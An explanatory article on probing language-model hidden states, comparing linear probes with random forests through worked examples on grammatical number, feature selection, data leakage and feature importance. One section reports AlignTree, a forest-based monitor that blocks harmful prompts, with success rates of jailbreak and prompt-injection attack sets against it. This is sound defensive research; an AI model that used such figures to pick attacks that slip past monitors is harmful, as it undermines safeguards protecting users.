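# Random-forest probes and linear probes: what they show about the concepts a model encodes

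## Hidden states, probes and the meanings of "encodes"

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept, such as whether a noun is plural or whether a sentence is true, from the internal numbers of a neural network. Researchers usually use a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of those numbers and compares it with a threshold. Some use a random forest instead, which averages the predictions of a collection of decision trees. The two can give different scores for the same concept in the same model, and researchers disagree about which score is better evidence about the model.

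### The hidden state

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every vector, drawing partly on the vectors of other tokens. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both sport and animals, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

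A hidden state is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. The running example here is Llama-3.1 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. Each of its hidden states consists of 4,096 numbers, called coordinates. The model has 32 layers, so a sentence of ten tokens produces 320 hidden states.

People can't interpret the numbers in a hidden state just by looking at them, because a single coordinate rarely has one meaning. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, cite a unit in an image classifier that responds strongly to both lipsticks and wild boars. This is why training a classifier to interpret the numbers is appealing.

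### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Llama's layer-16 hidden states contain information about the grammatical number of nouns. The procedure below closely follows Bau Lab's *Tutorial*.

1. The researcher collects sentences and labels one noun in each as singular or plural, with roughly equal numbers of both.
2. The researcher runs the model on the sentences with its weights frozen, so that nothing in the model changes.
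3. At the token of each labelled noun, the researcher stores the layer-16 vector. Two thousand sentences give a table of 2,000 rows and 4,096 columns, plus a column of labels.
4. A classifier trains on most of the rows, typically 80%. Another 10% serve for tuning its settings.
5. The researcher scores the classifier on the remaining rows, which it has never met.

What a probe detects depends a good deal on which texts the researcher chooses. Bau Lab warns that if most sentences about France also mention Paris, a probe for "France" may detect "Paris" instead. If the same nouns appear in the training and test rows, a probe for grammatical number can score well by memorising those nouns, so it is safer to test it on nouns that were left out of training entirely.

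For two classes, a linear probe usually takes the logistic form:

$$p(\text{plural}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},\qquad w\cdot h=w_1h_1+w_2h_2+\dots+w_{4096}h_{4096}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one weight for each coordinate and $b$ is a constant. The formula turns the sum $w\cdot h+b$ into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. The probe predicts "plural" when the probability exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when the sum is positive. Training adjusts the 4,097 numbers in $w$ and $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe gives less probability to the correct label. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the prediction depends only on how far a hidden state lies along it.

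A decision tree instead predicts a label through a chain of comparisons, each checking one coordinate of the hidden state against one threshold (for example, whether coordinate 812 is above 0.3). A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees, each trained on a different random resample of the data.

Two metrics are common for both kinds of probe. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. AUROC (or AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen plural noun gets a higher "plural" score than a randomly chosen singular one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Accuracy means little without the majority-class rate. If 95% of the test nouns are singular, a rule that ignores the hidden state and labels every noun "singular" is 95% accurate, so a probe's accuracy needs explaining only if it is higher than that. The same rule has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever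 the mix of classes.

### What Alain and Bengio measured

Fitting a separate linear probe at every layer goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They worked on image classifiers and used the many-class version of the formula above, $\text{softmax}(Wh+b)$. They compared probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, since a probe measures the model without changing it. In one classifier, ResNet-50, the probe error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first of sixteen blocks of layers and 31% after the last.

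Processing an image cannot add information about what is in it. By the data processing inequality, if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Later layers therefore hold no more information about the photograph than earlier ones, and usually less, but they arrange it better. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to the same file as a dump of raw bytes. The bytes contain more information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the picture.

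Their result separates how much information a hidden state contains from how easily a probe can extract it, and a probe score might measure either.

### Four claims in one word

When a probe scores well, researchers often write that the model "encodes" the concept. This can mean at least four things: that the information is present in the vector, that it is linearly accessible, that the model keeps it as a separate variable, or that the model uses it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. It draws slightly different distinctions, between carrying information, being useful for the system's goals, having a usable format and being in actual use.

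Grammatical number is a good case for testing the claims because the model's behaviour is easy to check. An English verb agrees with its subject in number. *Under the Hood* (2018) gives the example "The dog chases the cat", which is grammatical, whereas "The dog chase the cat" is not.

**Presence.** *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines a vector as encoding a concept if the mutual information between them exceeds some small threshold. The definition doesn't involve a probe. The condition is almost trivial to meet for the grammatical number of most nouns. "Dog" and "dogs" are different tokens with different starting vectors, so anyone with a complete list of those vectors could look up whether the noun is singular or plural. This is also true of a model with random weights that has learned nothing, since its starting vectors differ too.

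"Deer" has the same starting vector in the singular and the plural. In "one deer", the number has to reach the noun's vector from "one" through attention, which Solinsky and Pakhomov describe as the only point where information crosses from one token to another. So a single token's vector can gain information as it passes through the layers, even though the network's state as a whole cannot.

A claim of linear access is about the readout as well as the vector. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* treats decodability as relative to a family of readouts and a tolerated error, so a nonlinear probe may recover a concept that no linear probe can. Baker and colleagues compare this to the signals leaving the retina, which carry the identity of the object in view but need further processing by the brain before a simple readout can find it. They also compare it to an encrypted file, which represents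 its original contents only for someone with the key.

The random-weight model's vectors contain information about grammatical number, but a linear probe can make little use of it. The probe might fit the nouns it trained on, but training on "dog" and "dogs" would not help it classify "lamp" and "lamps". Linear probes are more useful on trained models. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) used them to find directions for subject number in BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks in sentences. BERT has 12 layers, and its vectors have 768 coordinates.

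A probe can work out a concept from other information in a hidden state, even if the model never represents that concept as a unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes this as the gap between a property that is computable from a representation and one that is encoded in it. A probe for grammatical number, for example, might rely on spelling. Most English plurals end in "s", so a hidden state that registered the final letter would support a rather good probe for plurality.

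Solinsky and Pakhomov have evidence against that explanation, though their results are untidy. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a hidden state as a short list of active features. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, they found eight features that were active on plural nouns and affected the choice of verb in sentences such as "The men that the dog sees". One was most active on words for people, including "men", "women" and "children", which have no final "s". Another was most active on concrete objects, and another on words to do with religion and the arts. The corresponding singular features were almost entirely missing, so the model seems to mark the plural and treat the singular as the default. In Llama-3.1 8B, a single plural feature dominated.

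Pythia seems to have a family of narrower variables where Llama has something closer to a single one. This count is uncertain because, as the paper acknowledges, whether such features are the model's real units remains a subjective judgement. If the count is right, a linear probe could add Pythia's eight features together and label nouns as accurately as it does in Llama, so its score would not show the difference between the two models.

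To test the same claim another way, Hao and Linzen altered BERT's hidden states along the number directions at words that are neither nouns nor verbs. The model predicted those words as well as before. Altering the states along eight random directions instead raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of 52.8 on average. This suggests that the number directions carry grammatical number and little else, although the hidden states of words without grammatical number may have had little along those directions to alter.

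If "encodes" means that the model uses a concept, the evidence has to come from changing the hidden state and watching the output. Hao and Linzen used the weight vectors of eight successive linear probes as directions for grammatical number and pushed each hidden state to the opposite side. BERT then had to choose between "is" and "are" in sentences like "The author that the teacher admires is happy". Its accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 15.4% after a change to every position at layer 8. Changing only the subject's position lowered accuracy to 57.5%, because by that layer the number information had spread to other words. The push went well past a mirror image, which would have turned a value of 3 along a number direction into −3 instead of −12. Gentler settings produced the same pattern with smaller effects.

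*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) used the models' gradients, without a probe, to find a single axis for grammatical number in each of six models, including Llama. The test prompts were phrases like "The key to the cabinets", where the last noun differs in number from the subject. The score was an AUC for how well the model's preference for plural verbs separated plural subjects from singular ones.

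| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 28 | AUC |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.81 |
| Only the number axis kept | 0.92 |
| Number axis removed | 0.21 |
| Number axis flipped | 0.09 |

Keeping one direction out of 4,096 was enough to preserve subject-verb agreement, and removing it made agreement collapse. Flipping that direction while the model generated text freely also disrupted agreement on verbs that had not been used to find it. Schiffman takes this as a sign of a "global grammatical-number variable". All four claims look sound for grammatical number in Llama.

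A model does not always use the information it contains. Solinsky and Pakhomov report that some of the features active on plural nouns in Pythia have no effect on the verb. Those features may serve some other purpose, such as choosing a pronoun later on, or none. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found a feature that pushed the model towards plural verbs whenever they switched it on, but the model did not normally rely on it for agreement across the relative clauses they tested. An intervention shows what effect a feature can have, which is close to showing that the model uses it, but not quite the same.

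### Probe capacity and the division of credit

Number is an unusually well-studied concept. For most other concepts, the only evidence is a probe score, which supports much less on its own. According to *Probes and Validity*, a short technical note, a part-of-speech probe that scores 95% shows only that part of speech is readable. Bau Lab imagines a probe that reaches 95% on the number of vowels in a sentence, a quantity the model probably doesn't use.

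How much we can conclude from the score depends on the probe's capacity, which is the range of input-to-label rules it can learn from the data it is given. A linear probe can place one flat boundary through the space of hidden states, while a random forest can divide the space into many boxes and label each one separately. With enough capacity and training data, a probe could learn which words are plural from vectors that only identify the word, so its high accuracy would reflect its own learning. Barez and colleagues point out that a complex probe's success alone does not show whether the model held the concept in a complicated form or the probe computed it.

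Researchers disagree about whether models store concepts in a simple form, so restricting everyone to weak probes is not an easy solution. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) lists three current hypotheses: that information is stored in individual neurons, that it is stored in linear subspaces, and that it may be stored in arbitrary nonlinear ones. A probe suited to one of these forms can miss a concept stored in another.

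Even a simple probe can score well on a model that has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio also attached linear probes to an image network before training, when its weights were random. On handwritten digits, the probes' error fell through the random layers from 8% to 2%, or 98% accuracy. For any probe result, from a random forest or a linear probe, we therefore need to ask how much of the accuracy is due to the model and how much to the probe.

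## How a 50-tree random forest with feature selection reads a hidden state

Training a linear probe adjusts the weights in a formula whose shape is fixed. The training algorithm for a random forest instead builds the forest's structure from the labelled hidden states, one comparison at a time, and makes some of its choices at random. The statistician Leo Breiman published the method in 2001, and researchers still use it in much the same form.

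### Growing one tree

The earlier table contains 2,000 Llama hidden states labelled singular or plural, with 1,600 rows for training. The algorithm grows each tree as follows.

1. It draws 1,600 rows at random from the training rows, putting each one back before the next draw. The result is a bootstrap resample. Some rows come up twice or more, and about 37% never come up.
2. It picks 64 of the 4,096 coordinates at random.
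3. For each of the 64, it tries every threshold that would divide the rows into two groups. It keeps the coordinate and threshold that best separate plural nouns from singular ones.
4. It divides the rows at that threshold and repeats steps 2 and 3 within each group, with a fresh draw of 64 coordinates every time.
5. It stops dividing a group once all the rows in it have the same label. Such a group is a leaf, and its label becomes the tree's prediction for any hidden state that ends up there.

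"Best" in step 3 usually means the largest fall in Gini impurity. For a group in which a share $p$ of the nouns is plural, the impurity is

$$G=1-p^2-(1-p)^2=2p(1-p)$$

Gini impurity is the chance that two random rows from a group have different labels, so it is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 for a group with only one label. Suppose the tree starts with 800 plural and 800 singular nouns, and the algorithm tries the comparison "coordinate 812 is above 0.3". If 700 rows pass, 600 of them plural, then 200 of the 900 remaining rows are plural. The two groups have impurities of 0.245 and 0.346, and their average, weighted by size, is 0.302. The comparison lowers the impurity by 0.198, and the algorithm uses it only if no other threshold on the 64 coordinates does better. Some researchers use entropy instead, but the choice seems to matter little. *The power of context* (2026), which used forests to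 tell Hindi near-synonyms apart, found no significant difference between the two measures.

At each split, a tree can choose from only 64 randomly drawn coordinates. If every tree could choose from all 4,096, most trees would start with the same few coordinates and make the same mistakes. *Neural Random Forests* (2016), a mathematical treatment, gives two purposes for the random draw: saving computation and making the trees differ. The square root of the total, here 64, is a common number to try. In *Decoding index finger position from EEG using random forests* (2015), a study of brain recordings, that rule gave 94 features out of 8,904 at each split.

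A fully grown tree reproduces the label of every row in its own resample, even when the label is wrong. Its predictions on new nouns are erratic, because changing a few rows in the resample can change an early comparison and everything below it. The forest relies on averaging across trees to cancel this out. To classify a new noun, the researcher runs its hidden state down all 50 trees and counts the votes. If 34 trees end at a plural leaf, the score is 34/50, or 0.68.

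The resampling leaves about 37% of the training rows out of each tree's sample, so roughly 18 of the 50 trees never train on a given row. Scoring each row with only those trees gives the out-of-bag accuracy, which estimates performance on new data without using the test rows.

### Why 50 trees are often enough

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single tree's prediction for a given noun, meaning how much that prediction changes from one tree to the next. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the predictions of two trees. The average of $B$ trees then has variance

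$$\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{B}$$

Adding trees shrinks only the second term. The first comes from what the trees have in common, mainly their training data, so averaging doesn't reduce it. With $\sigma^2=1$ and $\rho=0.2$, the variance is 0.28 for 10 trees, 0.216 for 50 and 0.202 for 500. Going from 50 trees to 500 takes ten times the computation and lowers the variance by about 7%.

Whatever the correlation $\rho$ between trees, averaging $B$ of them removes a share $1-1/B$ of the variance that averaging can remove, so 50 trees remove 98% of it. The remaining 2% matters only when the trees are nearly uncorrelated. If $\rho$ is 0.02, increasing the forest from 50 trees to 500 almost halves its variance, from about 0.040 to 0.022 of a single tree's variance. Trees that choose among thousands of mostly irrelevant coordinates are likely to be this weakly correlated, because each fits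 different noise. Fifty trees are therefore a safer choice after feature selection than before it.

Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026) used exactly 50 trees in *AlignTree*, a system that blocks harmful prompts to language models. They wanted a small number of shallow trees for computational efficiency, but they do not argue for 50 in particular. In the preprint version, *AlignTree* (2025), they also report a search over 36 settings, which combined 30, 50 or 70 trees with different limits on tree size, and conclude that the system is not very sensitive to these choices.

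On the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, an average of 14.1% of attacks of one type succeeded across the 36 settings, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, compared with only 6% at the published setting. Because the averages combine changes in the number of trees with changes in other settings, we can't tell how much of the spread comes from the number of trees.

*The power of context* gives more direct evidence for using 50 trees. It tested 200 forest sizes, ran each one 100 times, and chose 50 trees because accuracy did not improve significantly beyond that. But those forests classified Hindi words by their contexts, without using hidden states. Other language-model studies have used 100, 300 or 1,000 trees. Fifty is a reasonable practical setting for a probe, and a researcher can check it with little compute by doubling the number and seeing whether validation accuracy changes.

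A small forest gives coarse scores. Fifty fully grown trees can produce only 51 different scores, in steps of 0.02. This hardly affects accuracy, but it can matter for a monitor that must rarely raise a false alarm. If 0.3% of harmless texts get all 50 votes, the false-alarm rate can't go below 0.3% unless the monitor flags nothing. Ties also make the AUROC less precise, because it counts each tie as half a success. Shallower trees give finer scores, because their leaves can still contain examples of both classes. A leaf with nine plural nouns and three singular ones contributes 0.75 instead of a full vote.

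Each forest usually covers a single layer and a single concept, so the compute adds up as more layers and concepts are probed. Probing all 32 layers of Llama for grammatical number takes 1,600 trees, and doing the same for 20 concepts takes 32,000. A few concepts take little compute. AlignTree takes about three minutes to train in total on one graphics card, even for the largest models in the study.

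Concepts with many classes are harder to probe with random forests. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained a separate forest for each class at each layer to separate that class from all the others. This was manageable for eight kinds of inflection, such as singular nouns and past-tense verbs. Word identity had 7,848 classes, and they left out the forest results because they required too much computation. At 50 trees per forest, a 32-layer model would have needed about 12.6 million trees. A single forest can handle many classes at once, so their design accounted for part of this computation.

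### Choosing the coordinates

Random draws work well when many coordinates are informative. Suppose only ten of the 4,096 are. The chance that a draw of 64 contains none of the ten is

$$\binom{4086}{64}\Big/\binom{4096}{64}\approx 0.85$$

The algorithm therefore has to choose among 64 irrelevant coordinates at about 85% of splits. It still picks one, because in a finite sample some threshold always separates the labels slightly better than the rest. Each of these splits also divides the data, so fewer rows remain when an informative coordinate comes up. If a hidden state passes through ten comparisons, an informative coordinate was available at only one or two of them.

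Feature selection makes each split more likely to consider an informative coordinate. If the researcher first cuts the 4,096 coordinates to 100, keeps all ten informative ones, and tries 10 at each split, the chance of drawing no informative coordinate falls to about 33%. On a path of ten comparisons, six or seven can then be expected to include at least one. Feature selection matters less for a linear probe because its sum already includes every coordinate.

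The simplest selection method is the ANOVA F-test, which compares how far apart the class means are with how much the values vary within each class. For two classes of equal size,

$$F=\frac{n\,(m_1-m_0)^2}{4s^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of rows, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the coordinate's average values for plural and singular nouns, and $s$ is its standard deviation within a class. With 1,600 rows, a coordinate whose two means differ by a fifth of a standard deviation gets an $F$ of 16. An unrelated coordinate averages about 1. But among 4,096 unrelated coordinates the luckiest would typically reach about 14, so even a real effect of this size barely stands out.

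The F-test detects only a difference in means. If plural nouns had either very high or very low values of a coordinate, with singular nouns in between, the means could be equal and $F$ would be close to 1. A tree could still use that coordinate by placing one threshold on each side of the singular nouns. Mutual information would also detect the pattern, since it measures any kind of dependence between the coordinate and the label. Its estimate is noisier, though, because the researcher has to infer the shape of the dependence from the data. Both methods score one coordinate at a time, so they can discard two coordinates that are informative only together.

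Another option is to train a preliminary forest on all the coordinates and keep those it relied on most. This can retain coordinates that matter in combination. However, ten informative coordinates among 4,096 are just as hard for the preliminary forest to find, so it needs many more than 50 trees to rank them reliably.

### Selecting before the split

If a researcher selects coordinates using all 2,000 rows and only then sets the test rows aside, the test labels have influenced which coordinates the forest gets, even though the forest never trains on those rows.

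The effect is large enough to produce a good score from noise alone. Suppose all 4,096 coordinates are independent random noise. The 100 that happen to correlate best with the labels will have an average correlation of about 0.06 with them, in the test rows as well as the training rows, because both were used in the selection. A rule that adds up these 100 coordinates, each with the sign it has in the training rows, would classify about 72% of the held-out nouns correctly. With 200 sentences instead of 2,000, the chance correlations are larger and the rule would score about 97%. In both cases, its accuracy on nouns that played no part in the selection would be about 50%. A forest would pick up some of the same false signal.

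To avoid this, the researcher has to split the data first and score the coordinates on the training rows alone. With cross-validation, which rotates the held-out rows, the researcher has to repeat the selection in every round. Out-of-bag accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because even if 18 trees never trained on a row, its label may have influenced the choice of coordinates. Choosing the best of 32 layers by its test score is a milder version of the same mistake.

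Goren and colleagues show how to do this selection properly, although they select classifiers instead of coordinates. They trained a support vector machine with a curved boundary to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones at each layer and each of eight positions in the prompt, which makes 256 classifiers for a 32-layer model. They ranked the classifiers on separate validation prompts and kept the best 16. They also used five-fold cross-validation so that each classifier scored only prompts it had not trained on. A classifier does best on prompts it has already seen, so scores on those prompts would have looked more reliable than they are.

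### What researchers feed to forests

Researchers who train forests on model internals often reduce them to a few summaries first. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) tried both raw coordinates and summaries to predict whether a model's answer to a factual question would be correct. For each of six models, they trained one forest per layer on the hidden state at the first token of the answer, with no feature selection. They chose this method because it is simple, captures nonlinear patterns, had worked well in earlier research and lets researchers analyze feature importance.

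Their forests had a maximum depth of 10 and 300 trees, the largest of the three sizes tried (100, 200 and 300), so the search does not show where adding trees would have stopped helping. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy at the best layer of Llama 3 8B was 75.9%, against a majority-class rate of 69.9%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 78.2% and 56.7%.

The summaries came from the logit lens, a technique that multiplies a hidden state by the model's own output matrix to see which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Liu and colleagues recorded statistics of these early predictions, such as how widely they spread the probability over different tokens. They describe the forests on raw hidden states as nearly as good as the forests on these statistics. For accuracy this is often fair. The AUROC on TriviaQA tells against it:

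| Model | Raw hidden state, best layer | Logit-lens statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.647 | 0.790 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.631 | 0.847 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.647 | 0.835 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.616 | 0.747 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.774 | 0.826 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.735 | 0.812 |

A likely reason is that the output matrix has already combined thousands of coordinates into a few meaningful quantities, which a tree does badly by itself. The comparison is confounded, though, because the logit-lens forests received statistics from every layer at once.

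Liu and colleagues also found that rescaling each coordinate to a standard mean and variance made almost no difference. This follows from how trees split rows. If the researcher doubles every value of a coordinate, the algorithm can double the threshold and split the rows exactly as before.

*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) describes MICE, a system that decides when to trust a model's tool calls, which are instructions to outside software, such as a request for a weather forecast. For Llama 3 8B, the forest in MICE has only 32 inputs. MICE uses the logit lens to decode a draft of the call from each of the first 31 layers, and the similarity of each draft to the final version is one input. The last input is the model's confidence, the product of its token probabilities. The idea, according to *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026), is that a call that takes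 shape gradually should be more trustworthy than one that appears suddenly in the final layer.

The MICE forest has 1,000 trees and tries up to 10 of the 32 inputs at each split, so a split usually has an informative input to choose from. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues scored its decisions, giving 1 point for a correct tool call, 0 for no call, and a penalty for a wrong call. The forest's score on Llama 3 8B, averaged over penalties of all sizes, was 0.144. The better of two methods that only recalibrated the model's confidence scored 0.118, and a logistic regression on the same inputs also scored lower than the forest. When tested on a tool missing from the training data, the forest scored 0.096, below both recalibration methods. ACUTE, the successor to MICE, uses different inputs and a different classifier.

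By contrast, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, used inputs describing the 352,256 neurons in the feed-forward layers of Llama2-7B, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. They estimated how much raising each neuron's activation would change the probability of each possible answer to a multiple-choice question. For each neuron, their forest, Tree-Probe, used the answer that the neuron affected most strongly. It had 100 trees with no depth limit, the default settings of a popular software library.

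Across 22 language tasks, Tree-Probe did significantly better than simpler probes that took a majority vote among neurons. Zhao and colleagues conclude that interactions among neurons are crucial to representing language skills, but the comparison doesn't establish this. A majority vote gives every chosen neuron the same weight, whereas a forest can favour reliable neurons by splitting on them more often. A weighted sum would have been a better baseline because it could also favour reliable neurons, but without using interactions.

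The experiments also varied the number and depth of the trees. Paraphrase recognition benefited more from deeper trees, and commonsense questions benefited more from additional trees. This does not settle whether the forest relies on interactions between neurons either, because a tree needs depth even to add up independent evidence from many neurons.

AlignTree's forest reads 48 numbers in a 32-layer model. Sixteen are the harmfulness scores from the selected support vector machines. The other 32 measure how far the hidden state at each layer lies along a refusal direction, which Goren and colleagues found by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. On held-out prompts the Llama-3.1 8B version was 98.9% accurate. In tests against attacks, with lower figures better, the share that succeeded was as follows:

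| Attack set | Llama-3.1 8B alone | With AlignTree | Qwen2.5-0.5B alone | With AlignTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareGen | 9% | 5% | 91% | 4% |
| PromptInject | 43% | 18% | 50% | 41% |
| PAIR | 14% | 9% | 51% | 6% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 0% | 48% | 0% |

The forest's training data included other examples from PAIR and AutoDAN, so MalwareGen and PromptInject are better tests of whether it generalises. The system stopped nearly all the malware requests to Qwen but few of the injected instructions.

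Both groups of inputs seem to be necessary. On malware requests to Qwen, a forest with only the refusal measurements let 89% through, one with only the support vector machine scores let 33% through, and the full system let 4% through. Every version in this comparison used a forest, so the experiment does not show how a forest compares with a simpler way of combining the 48 numbers.

### Reading feature importance

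A researcher can follow how a single tree reaches its decision, but 50 fully grown trees contain too many comparisons to read one by one, so researchers usually rank the features by importance instead. Even so, researchers often choose forests because they consider them interpretable. *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (2020) used a forest of 3,000 trees for each electrode to predict what kind of image a person was looking at, on the grounds that a researcher can follow how a forest reaches its decision.

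The standard measure of a coordinate's importance adds up the decreases in Gini impurity at every split that uses the coordinate, weighted by the number of rows at the split, and averages the total over the trees. In the example above, the first comparison would add 0.198 to coordinate 812's total for that tree. Irrelevant coordinates also get positive scores, because fully grown trees keep splitting until they have fitted the noise in their training rows. If 85% of splits have only irrelevant coordinates to choose from, the combined score of those coordinates can be large.

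Correlated coordinates also distort the ranking because they share importance. Suppose coordinates 812 and 2,950 are near copies, and 812 would have an importance of 0.30 if it were alone. The forest uses whichever one the random draw offers, so each ends up with about 0.15. A third coordinate with an importance of 0.20 then ranks above both, although it is less informative. A small forest may split the importance unevenly between the two copies, and a different random seed can then reverse their order.

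The main alternative, permutation importance, has a similar weakness. It measures how much accuracy falls when the researcher shuffles one coordinate's values across the test rows. If another coordinate is nearly a copy of the first, shuffling either one alone hardly lowers accuracy, so both seem unimportant.

The MICE results show that an input can rank high in importance and still predict poorly on its own. The model's own confidence was roughly three times as important as any other input, yet a forest with confidence as its only input performed extremely poorly, probably because deep trees with a single input mostly fit noise. The importances of the 31 similarity scores showed no obvious pattern. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues suggest that these importances may be underdetermined, meaning that the data do not fix how the forest divides importance among the scores.

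Liu and colleagues found something similar with the logit-lens statistics. Statistics from the final layer had the highest importance in all six models, but they were replaceable. Forests that used only the other layers did about as well as forests that used every layer, and better than forests that used only the final layer.

Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of redundancy directly, using a majority-vote probe instead of a forest. They ranked Llama2-7B's neurons by how consistently each one indicated the right answer, then built separate probes from groups of 64 consecutively ranked neurons. Accuracy declined only gradually down the ranking, and even the probes built from the lowest-ranked neurons did better than random guessing.

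Even a stable ranking of raw hidden-state coordinates would be hard to interpret, because a coordinate such as number 812 in a Llama hidden state has no meaning that a person can state, unlike the inputs in MICE (for example, "the similarity of layer 25's draft to the final call"). If a forest ranks coordinate 812 first for grammatical number, that mainly shows what this forest relied on given its training data, and it is only indirect evidence about Llama.

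## Which patterns a linear probe and a random forest can each read

A random forest often scores lower than a linear probe, even though it can learn rules that no linear probe can. Each comparison in a tree uses a single coordinate, while a linear probe takes a weighted sum of all 4,096, and some concepts can be read only from that sum.

### A concept spread over every coordinate

Suppose Llama marks a plural noun by raising all 4,096 coordinates of the noun's hidden state by 1/16. Each coordinate has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the mark is barely detectable in any one of them. But the average plural and singular hidden states are $\sqrt{4096\times(1/16)^2}=4$ apart.

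Adding up $k$ coordinates multiplies the gap between the classes by $k$, but it multiplies the noise by only $\sqrt{k}$, because independent errors partly cancel. The best accuracy that any probe can reach from $k$ coordinates is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{k}}{32}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

| Coordinates the probe can read | Best possible accuracy |
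|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% |
| 10 | 53.9% |
| 100 | 62.3% |
| 500 | 75.8% |
| 1,681 | 90.0% |
| 4,096 | 97.7% |

A linear probe that gives every coordinate the same weight can read the pattern in the bottom row, while a single split in a tree can read only the one in the top row.

Feature selection makes things worse here. Whichever 100 coordinates the researcher keeps, no probe can exceed about 62% accuracy, because each of the 3,996 discarded coordinates was just as informative as those kept. Selection helped in the earlier example because only ten coordinates carried any information.

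Without selection, a forest of 50 trees still checks too few coordinates. If a hidden state passes through about ten comparisons in each tree, the forest checks at most 500 of its coordinates, which limits accuracy to about 76%. A real forest would do worse, because each comparison shows only which side of a threshold a value falls on, and the algorithm has to choose its thresholds from noisy data. Adding trees would help more than usual, because the trees would be almost uncorrelated.

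97.7% is also the upper limit for the linear probe, which has to estimate 4,096 weights from the training data. A simple probe that uses the difference between the plural and singular averages as its weights would get about 94% with 1,600 training rows.

Suppose a noun is plural whenever coordinates 17 and 905 add up to more than zero, and both follow a standard normal distribution. A linear probe can represent this slanted boundary exactly, but a tree splits on one coordinate at a time, so it has to approximate the slope with a staircase. Splitting coordinate 17 at zero gets 75% of nouns right, and the best split of each half on coordinate 905 raises this to 87.5%. Further gains take more splits, and each split leaves fewer rows for learning the next. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* (2025) describes the result as deeper trees and fragmented decision regions.

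"Oblique" forests avoid the staircase by splitting on weighted sums of coordinates, but they are slower to train. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* estimates how the prediction changes along each direction, uses those estimates to transform the data, and then trains an ordinary forest. On its benchmarks, this method was more accurate than oblique forests that were considerably more complex. AlignTree's hand-designed refusal measurements have a similar effect, since they are already sums over all the coordinates.

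### Rotating the hidden states

Now suppose the whole gap of 4 is in coordinate 812 and the other 4,095 contain only noise. Comparing that coordinate with a single threshold classifies 97.7% of nouns correctly. Its F-score is about 6,400, so feature selection will keep it, and a forest trained on the selected coordinates should come close to 97.7%.

The second example is a rotation of the first in the 4,096-dimensional space, so the two clouds of hidden states keep the same shape and stay the same distance apart. The forest's performance improves from poor to nearly perfect because the direction that separates the classes now runs along an axis.

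A linear probe can't tell the two examples apart. If $R$ is a rotation matrix, then

$$w\cdot h=(Rw)\cdot(Rh)$$

so for every set of weights $w$ on the original hidden states, the weights $Rw$ give identical predictions on the rotated ones. An unregularised linear probe therefore has the same accuracy after rotation, provided that the researcher retrains it. So does one with an L2 penalty, which charges for the squared length of $w$, because rotation preserves length. An L1 penalty charges for the sum of the absolute weights. It pushes most weights to zero, and its effect does depend on the axes.

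Indifference to rotation can make a linear probe need more training data. With 1,600 rows, the simple linear probe gets about 94% in this example, as it did in the first, because it spreads some weight over thousands of useless coordinates. Ng proved in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (2004) that any rotationally invariant learner can need training examples at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features. For logistic regression with an L1 penalty, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. A forest with good feature selection can thus beat an ordinary linear probe even on a perfectly linear concept, if the concept sits in a few coordinates and data are scarce.

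A researcher can test whether a random forest depends on particular coordinates by applying the same random rotation to the training and test hidden states, then retraining both probes. Rotation preserves all the information in the vectors, so if the forest's accuracy falls, it was relying on how the concept lined up with particular coordinates. If the forest scores poorly both before and after the rotation while the linear probe scores well, the concept probably lies along a direction that mixes many coordinates. Results can vary between rotations, so it makes sense to average over several.

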